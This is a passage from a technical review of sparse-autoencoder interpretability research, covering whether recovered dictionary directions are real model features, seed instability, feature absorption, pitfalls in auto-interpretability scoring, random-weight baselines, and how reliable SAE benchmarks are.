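The grokking networks fit the first row because they kept their perfect training scores while their answers to new sums became correct. The image classifier with false labels also fits, although its training error on those labels rose sharply. Anyone who looked only at that error would have thought the edit had ruined the classifier. The edited language model is a mixed case, because it stopped reciting and kept its logical reasoning but predicted ordinary text less well and lost many rare facts. A weight-sparse transformer that predicts code worse than a dense one of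 the same size is underfitting, even if its circuits are readable.

Rare cases need a separate test because they barely affect the average. If a concept comes up in one test question out of 10,000 and the model goes from always right to always wrong on it, the overall error rises by only 0.01 percentage points. A researcher interested in one concept should therefore collect examples of it, including unusual ones, and compare the model's answers before and after the simplification.

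Testing several levels of sparsity also helps. In *Sparse Double Descent* (2022), He and colleagues pruned image classifiers trained with some false labels. As they removed more weights, accuracy on new images fell, rose, then fell again. They attribute the first fall to worse overfitting, the rise to less overfitting, and the final fall to the loss of useful information. A researcher who tested only one level could have concluded that pruning helps or that it hurts, depending on the level.

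## Checking that the recovered directions exist in the model

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of directions whether or not the model uses them, and very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if only one set of directions, ignoring their order, would fit unlimited data. Suppose a model stores two features at right angles in a plane. If both are always present, with strengths drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the activations form a round cloud, and any two perpendicular axes describe it equally well. If each feature is instead present on one input in ten, independently of the other, then 18 out of every 19 nonzero activations contain only one feature. Those activations lie on two lines, which are the directions we want to recover.

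Sparsity therefore helps identify the directions, but it isn't enough by itself. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) reviews the classical proofs that training can find the true dictionary. These proofs typically assume that features occur independently and that their directions don't overlap much. Real text routinely violates the independence assumption. For example, San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge tend to be mentioned together.

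Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that as the amount of data grows, an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of it ends up with the same directions as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes identifiability, meaning that only one dictionary achieves the lowest possible loss, and that training gets close to that loss. The dictionary with the lowest loss can still be wrong, like the blended ones that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low.

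The autoencoder's design can also bend the directions. Suppose the encoder reads with the same unit-length directions that the decoder writes with, and has no offsets. Two latents are active at strengths z₁ and z₂, and the cosine similarity of their directions is ρ. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If these strengths rebuild the activation as well as possible, the remaining error is perpendicular to both directions, so the encoder reads the first latent as

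z₁ + ρz₂

This equals z₁ only if ρ is zero. Training therefore pushes latents that are often active together towards right angles with each other, even if the model's own features overlap. Costa and Tolooshams derived this effect and found it in autoencoders trained on the small model Pythia 160M. Separate encoder weights and offsets, which most autoencoders have, reduce the effect.

### A test with 3,200 known features

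Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them on average, with strengths around 1. They then trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). For each true feature, they measured recovery as its cosine similarity with the closest latent.

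In one version, every feature occurred in one activation out of 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

In the other version, the frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The roughly fivefold difference in true features was therefore not visible in explained variance.

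A dictionary that leaves out rare features loses little accuracy. Here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest 57% account for little more than 1%.

Directions that aren't true features can also reconstruct activations quite well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about a third with it and accounts for roughly a tenth of the activation's squared length. Twenty well-chosen directions can account for most of the squared length, even if none of them is a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues note that theory predicts such failures, because dictionary learning is computationally intractable in general and its solution needn't be unique.

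They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. That may be right, but the number of features present varied, mostly between 16 and 24, so a limit of exactly 20 was slightly wrong for most activations. BatchTopK's flexible limit should have suited the data better. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to a real model. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, TopK dictionaries with partly random weights did nearly as well on the usual tests as fully trained ones.

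The experiment is unrealistic in two ways. Its features occur independently, which should make them easier to find. The 3,200 random directions are also crowded into 100 dimensions, which should have the opposite effect, since each has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35 or −0.35. *SynthSAEBench* uses a less crowded space, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.15. The paper estimates that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to be as crowded as this benchmark.

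*SynthSAEBench* also makes some features occur together and arranges others in hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be present only when "dog" is. The autoencoders have just 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because autoencoders for real models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features. The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it and combines the detector's misses and false alarms into an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The best autoencoders scored about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations and the autoencoders failed to isolate it. The features are all straight directions by construction, so features of some other shape can't explain the failure.

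Matching pursuit, the type with the best reconstructions, has a more powerful encoder, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next. Because this encoder used accidental overlaps between directions, its reconstructions improved when the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, while its already poor recovery of the directions got worse.

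The two studies differ on which design is best, so it would be premature to trust a dictionary because of its type. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents in the benchmark's own experiments, but they came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK, which came first. Korznikov and colleagues used their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, and the original comparison didn't include plain TopK.

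### Training again with another seed or more data

For a real model, researchers can at least test whether a second training run finds the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

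By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. New latents kept appearing in additional runs. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model correctly predicted whether the latent was active in 86.5% of test cases. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no reason to think that the model distinguished such country names.

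Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears across runs. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test was easier, since it compared only decoder directions and let several latents share one match. More training reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

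The amount of training data matters more than one would guess from reconstruction scores. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million. The table shows the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test against the dictionary trained on 500 million activations.

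| Activations used in training | BatchTopK | ReLU with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Agreement is higher under a looser comparison. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder directions of 67% of BatchTopK latents had the same partner in the large dictionary, but most of these partners were not very similar. In one ReLU example, a latent for medical words had a partner for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number in their dictionaries. This would be unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement comes from the starting point.

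Similar directions can also have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies the image model DINOv2, recommends also reporting how many matched pairs contain features whose removal affects the output in similar ways. The share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Neither agreement nor disagreement between training runs settles whether a direction exists in the model. If blending two features lowers the loss, every run may produce the same blend. A dictionary too small to hold every feature may include one rare feature in one run and a different one in the next, even though the model has both. It is still worth testing whether a direction reappears across seeds, because one that depends on the seed can't support a claim about the model without further evidence.

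### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that larger dictionaries would converge on a canonical list of features, one that is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this partly through stitching experiments, which insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some latents improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so it had been incomplete. Others could only replace existing latents that behaved similarly.

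The researchers also trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It often split a latent from a large dictionary into several latents resembling those of a smaller one. For instance, a latent for Paris might be the sum of one for France and one for capital cities. So the small dictionaries were incomplete, and the latents in the large ones were not basic units.

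The smaller parts aren't necessarily the real units, just as Grindrod's strips of paper weren't units of meaning. A meta-SAE also has the same identifiability problem as any other autoencoder. The researchers recommend either looking for canonical units with other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

### Splitting and absorption

Much of the difference between dictionaries of different sizes comes from feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one, as happened to the San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. In a related problem, feature absorption, the general latent remains but is inactive in some of the cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose mention an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a latent for words starting with L stays inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

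To see why training favours this, let f be the model's direction for "starts with L" and g its direction for "lion". Suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation for "lamp" is f and the activation for "lion" is f + g. A dictionary with latents along f and g describes both words correctly, but it uses two active latents for "lion", with a total activation of 2.

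Now replace the latent along g with one along

h = (f + g)/√2

The word "lion" is now √2 × h, so it needs only one active latent, with an activation of about 1.41, while "lamp" is still f. Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the second is sparser, so an L1 penalty and a limit on L0 would both favour it. An ordinary encoder can also produce these activations. If its weights for the L latent are f − g, that latent's activation is 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

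The latent along f now means "starts with L, except for lion". If "lion" makes up 1% of the words starting with L, the latent is correct on the other 99%, and the texts that activate it most strongly don't reveal the exception. Someone who tested the latent on "lion" might conclude that the model doesn't represent the word's first letter. A probe along f would correct this mistake, because it reads 1 for "lion" too.

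This works only because "lion" always starts with L. If g sometimes occurred without f, the second dictionary would have to subtract f from h, and latents can't have negative strengths. Absorption is therefore a risk wherever a narrow concept implies a broader one. For example, a latent for bridges in general could be inactive on the Golden Gate Bridge. In Claude 3 Sonnet, at least one latent for the word "bridge" was active there along with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, so any absorption was incomplete.

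Splitting may make the general latent disappear if "lamp", "ladder" and "lemon" also get their own latents, each containing a share of f. Each narrow latent can then have an accurate label, but no latent stands for the first letter, even though the model still represents it. A researcher who wanted to remove the first-letter information would have to find every latent that contains some of it.

More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations often did better on a standard absorption test than those trained on 500 million. Absorption probably isn't the main reason that dictionaries trained from different seeds learn different features, though. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their dictionaries for MLP outputs, but they warn that the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

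### Concepts that form a curve or a region

Every feature discussed so far has been a single direction, but some concepts have a different shape. Costa and Tolooshams cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a cycle, which makes sense because January follows December. Researchers call a curve or surface that represents a concept a concept manifold.

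Suppose a model stores the time of day as a position on a circle. No single direction can represent it, because a direction that distinguishes noon from midnight has the same value at six in the morning and six in the evening. A dictionary can cover the circle with several latents, each active on its own stretch. Eight evenly spaced latents, with only the nearest one active, explain 95% of the variance wherever the first one is placed. One dictionary may therefore have a latent for three o'clock and another a latent for half past four. Both dictionaries describe the model's circle well, but neither time has a special place on it.

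A concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents, so we should expect sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds to divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute essentially this argument to Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

A latent with an ordinary ReLU encoder can also fail to match a concept that occupies a bounded region, because it is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a model stores temperature along a line, such a latent can respond to everything above 30 degrees, but not to lukewarm water alone. An encoder that compares latents with each other, as TopK does, can have a latent that is active only in the middle of the line. Costa and Tolooshams cite Hindupur and colleagues (2025) for the point that every type of sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged,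 and works best where they hold. *SynthSAEBench* mentions, as a possible extension, another proposal, in which attention arranges activations in regions with flat faces and corners. Each activation would then be a mixture of corners instead of a sum of independent features.

### How much the instability matters

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point out that the latents most likely to vary between runs are often the least important. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, latents that returned in nearly every run were active more than twice as often as those that almost never returned. The researchers removed some of the stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower frequency. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The unstable latents also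 tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

These checks support claims about a model's most common features better than a claim about a rare one, such as a feature for one bridge. Dictionaries missed the rare features in the artificial data, and latents for rare features are less likely to return in another run. Frequency doesn't guarantee that a latent will return, though, because Paulo and Belrose also found frequent latents that no other seed reproduced.

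Some designs are much more stable than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Latents that return in at least 95% of runs | Latents that return in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
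| HierarchicalTopK, trained at several values of k at once | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

Stable features are not necessarily correct, since a method that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly stable. BatchTopK was practically as stable as TopK, yet TopK recovered far more features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The ReLU autoencoder was the most stable of all, but it reconstructs less than TopK does at a lower L0.

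Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the latents from many runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. When the researchers continued training, some latents drifted back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

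A stronger reply is that dictionaries can differ and still describe the same structure, just as two maps of a city can have grids at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Training runs with different seeds found the ordinary features almost every time. They found the individual features in the plane only about a quarter of the time, but found the plane much more consistently. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also lay mostly in the same subspace, or set of dimensions.

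The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the artificial example makes it look. The subspace of the unstable latents has an effective size of over 450 dimensions, about 60% of the layer's 768. Finding such a large subspace twice is much weaker evidence than finding the same plane twice, and it doesn't show which concept the shared dimensions carry. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise, but not that it explains every unstable latent.

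Korznikov and colleagues raise a different objection, that labeling, amplifying and removing latents one at a time makes sense only if single latents correspond to something in the model. Paulo and Belrose accept that single latents often don't, and regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features a model uses. On that view, a researcher interested in the Golden Gate Bridge should train several dictionaries, collect every latent that responds to the bridge in each, and check whether these groups cover the same directions. If they do, each group is a better candidate for the model's feature than any of its members.

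## Checking that a label fits and that training produced the feature

Even if several dictionaries contain latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and point in roughly the same direction, their labels could still be wrong, because the labeler, usually a language model, saw only a few of the texts that activated each latent. An accurate label wouldn't show that the network had learned the concept from training either, since dictionaries for networks with random weights also contain latents with accurate labels.

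### How auto-interpretability scoring works

A dictionary has too many labels for people to check, so language models usually check them too. Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical procedure with 200 randomly chosen latents. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the texts on which it was most active and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then tested the description on 100 other texts, 50 on which the latent was active at varying strengths and 50 drawn at random from those on which it was inactive. A second copy of GPT-4o mini read the description and predicted whether the latent would be active on each text. The auto-interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 50%.

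In the original version, which Bills and colleagues developed for neurons in 2023, the second model predicts how strongly the neuron is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. This takes a lot of computation, so Heap and colleagues used a test that takes less, called fuzzing. They marked some tokens in each text, sometimes the ones on which the latent was active and sometimes others, and a language model used the description to judge which texts had the right tokens marked. Unlike the 100-text test, fuzzing checks whether the description identifies the words that activate the latent, and not only the texts they appear in.

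A low score may be the grader's mistake. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked at latents that scored badly even though they responded reliably to texts of one kind. Most of these latents seemed easy to interpret. A high score can also be misleading because of how researchers choose the test texts.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent is specific if the concept is present whenever the latent is active, and sensitive if the latent is active whenever the concept is present. Statisticians usually call these measures precision and recall.

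Suppose a concept occurs in 1,000 out of a million texts, and a latent is active on 200 of those and nowhere else. The latent has perfect specificity but only 20% sensitivity. In a test like the one above, all 50 activating texts contain the concept, so the label predicts them correctly. The other 50 come from the 999,800 texts on which the latent is inactive. Only 800 of these contain the concept, so there is about a 4% chance that the sample includes any of them. The label's expected score is 99.96%, although the latent misses four out of five cases. If the latent were active on only 10 of the 1,000 texts, the expected score would still be 99.95%.

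Other measures vary widely in whether they reveal the problem.

| Measure | Score in this example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts | 99.96% |
| Accuracy on all million texts | 99.92% |
| AUC (the chance that the label ranks an activating text above a non-activating one, counting ties as half) | 0.9996 |
| Correlation between concept and latent, over all texts | 0.45 |
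| F1 (combines specificity and sensitivity) | 0.33 |
| Overlap (texts with both, divided by texts with either) | 0.20 |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures. They took units in image and language models, with the best-fitting label for each, and altered the labels in two ways. One test made the concept too narrow by removing the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, and the other made it too broad by adding the label to random inputs until twice as many had it. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. The scores for F1, overlap and ordinary correlation did so for at least 93% of the units, but when the label became too broad, accuracy fell for only 70% and AUC for 59%. Correlation also fell for only 60% when half the sample consisted of the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, as in many published evaluations.

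Rare concepts caused most of the failures. In simulations where the concept occurred in more than a tenth of the inputs, nearly every measure detected that the label was too broad. When the concept was rare, the scores from the failing measures hardly changed, because almost all inputs lacked the concept and left the unit inactive, whichever label was correct. Sparse autoencoders produce latents that are rarely active, so the failing measures are a poor choice for testing their labels.

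A sample split evenly between texts that mention the concept and texts that don't can also mislead. Suppose a latent is active on every text that mentions the bridge and on one in 1,000 of all other texts. If a researcher tests it on 100 texts of each kind, there is a 90% chance that it will be active only on those that mention the bridge. But if only one text in 1,000 mentions the bridge, half of the latent's activations are on something else. Researchers therefore need one sample drawn from the latent's activations, to measure specificity, and another drawn from texts about the concept, to measure sensitivity.

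### Latents that miss their own concept

When a latent is inactive on a text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the latent has a gap. A latent labelled "bridges" might respond only to suspension bridges, in which case a narrower label would solve the problem. Tian and colleagues wanted to measure gaps separately, so they left out the label. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a set of 15 short passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent.

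They applied this to a public dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth. A good score usually went with good sensitivity, but not reliably enough to assume it for a particular latent.

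To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written bad passages, annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared new passages with a latent's original ones without knowing where the new ones came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 failed passages to be unrelated.

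Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of autoencoder tested, including Matryoshka autoencoders. Absorption by narrower latents is one possible cause. Dictionaries with more active latents per token had slightly higher sensitivity.

These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues could test a latent only if it was active at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded when they cut its passages down to about 20 tokens. In the widest dictionaries, 79% of latents failed one of these conditions.

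The method also can't show that a label is too broad. If a latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge only in travel writing, GPT-4.1 mini will receive examples of travel writing and produce more of it, and the latent may score 100%. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would still be wrong for news reports and engineering papers, where the latent doesn't respond to the bridge. To catch this, researchers have to collect texts about the bridge without using the latent to choose them.

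### Dictionaries with random parts

Even a label that passes these tests may not tell us much, because an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents could produce some good matches without finding the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values, so that those parts couldn't learn. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions in the dictionary are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
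- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. The autoencoder learns only the thresholds at which latents become active and the directions in the decoder.

According to the abstract, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can identify a known property, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

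Each of these figures is the best baseline's score on that test. The soft-frozen decoder did best on interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder did best on probing. The full results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, are less even.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
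| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given feature f. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

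has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the rules allow it. But its similarity with f is 0.6, about 30 times what two random directions typically have. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature. That is correct, but it only rules out a perfect match with the feature.

They also tried stricter limits. With a required similarity of 0.95, a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a chosen feature, and the editing score was 0.68. The frozen decoder, which allows no movement, scored 0.55. So the small amount of movement that the soft-frozen decoder allows seems to contribute a lot to its editing score.

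The interpretability result has a similar weakness. An auto-interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen autoencoder's encoder is fully trained. The autoencoder with a frozen encoder is a more relevant comparison. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Still, if the sample was typical, a dictionary of 73,728 latents with a random encoder would contain about 22,000 that score above 0.7, including sensible-looking ones like those Korznikov and colleagues found for measurements and for words about kindness. One well-labelled latent is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a feature of the model.

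The size of the search explains the sparse probing results. Researchers search the whole dictionary for the latent that best separates, say, French from English text, and among tens of thousands of latents, some will do so fairly well by chance.

The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.527, and one baseline scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and identified concepts no better than guessing. Nearly all of the autoencoder's score on this model was therefore possible without useful latents.

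Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than a baseline in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. With only three training runs per variant, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the rest. Training the autoencoder usually helps, but good scores on the usual metrics are weaker evidence about its latents than they appear. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They would see stronger evidence of real features if a new type of autoencoder clearly beat all three baselines.

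### Models with random weights

Korznikov and colleagues used activations from trained language models, so even a latent with random encoder weights could pick up something the model had learned. Heap and colleagues instead randomised the language model and trained the autoencoders normally. This gives a null model, a comparison without the learning being tested.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token. A third version was the original network before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

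For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, and only the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The result for small models fits an earlier one by Bricken and colleagues, who could easily tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its interpretability scores.

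The latents themselves were different, though. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated each latent most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on the first token in the vocabulary, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. The entropy is 0 for a latent that responds only to "bridge" and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens.

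In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, so later latents were less tied to particular words. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, and latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'bridge'" can be accurate for such a latent, which is how the random models got good scores.

High entropy isn't enough to show that a latent is abstract. The noise control had the highest entropy because its latents responded to unrelated tokens. A latent is a better candidate for an abstract concept if it has both high entropy and an accurate description. Heap and colleagues regard entropy as only a preliminary measure, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn no more from trained models than from random ones.

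The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to text in several scripts and to photographs. These inputs have no tokens in common, so a network with random weights and random embeddings would be unlikely to give them similar activations. Training almost certainly produced that similarity, though no one outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment with random weights on that model.

### Why random networks have interpretable latents

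Language is sparse before any network processes it. A word like "serendipitous" is absent from nearly every sentence and means much the same thing each time it appears. A network with random weights still gives every token its own vector, so its first activations already have the form that a sparse autoencoder is designed to find, with many directions and very few present at once.

Later layers needn't destroy this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Fz, where the columns of F are directions and z is a list of mostly zero strengths. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

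Wx = (WF)z

The directions change from F to WF, but the list z stays the same, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small nonlinear network with random weights. They fed it either ordinary word vectors or random noise with the same mean and variance. In both cases, autoencoders could describe the network's output more sparsely than its input at the same accuracy. A random network may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. They do not determine which effect matters more in large models.

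In chess, by contrast, autoencoders recovered considerably more of the game's structure from trained models than from models with random weights, according to Heap and colleagues. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on a small model that had learned chess from the move lists of 16 million games. They listed facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", with one fact for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each fact, they found the latent that detected it with the highest F1, then averaged these scores.

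The difference makes sense because the facts are about the board, while the model's input is only the moves. The move "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but the knight may stay there unmentioned for thirty moves, or the opponent may capture it. To represent the knight at move 20, a network has to combine the earlier moves correctly, and random weights would do that only by luck. Facts about the board are also much less sparse than words, since half the squares are occupied at the start of a game. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) makes the same observation about Othello, and its dictionaries for an Othello model had far more active latents than is usual for language.

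Karvonen and colleagues also used a stricter test, which may explain part of the contrast. They chose the facts in advance and measured F1, so responding accurately to something else did not raise a latent's score. In auto-interpretability scoring, the label is written to fit whatever the latent responds to, so a detector for a single word can score as well as a detector for an idea. To find out whether a language model represents bridges, a researcher could likewise list facts about bridges that can't be inferred from any single word, and test the latents on those.

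Training the language model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because some latents may still reflect the researchers' choice of text more than what the model learned. A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, describes a hypothetical model that never saw Wikipedia in training. If researchers train a dictionary on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia, they may well find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, a pattern the model had no reason to learn. Using the same text to train the model and the dictionary would make this less likely, but a pattern could still be common in the text without the model using it.

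### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers often compare dictionaries with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests that includes auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of these tests. It checked whether each test gave the same score when repeated on the same dictionary, could tell dictionaries apart during training, and agreed with the truth on artificial data with known features.

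Two of the tests failed badly. One trains a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents linked to gender are removed. The other measures whether removing latents harms the classifier for one category more than the classifiers for related categories. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained, as if an untrained dictionary were better. Even when it removed just ten, the bias test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

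Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with the ground truth, but good dictionaries all scored too close to the maximum to tell apart. With 16 latents, nearly every dictionary identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between a dictionary's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable test overall.

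Chanin couldn't compare auto-interpretability scores with the truth, because the method needs real text and nobody knows the true features of a real model. But he could measure the noise in the scores. On one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. For standard sparse probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, larger than the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found between fully trained autoencoders and those with a frozen decoder. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but the gap still wasn't statistically significant.

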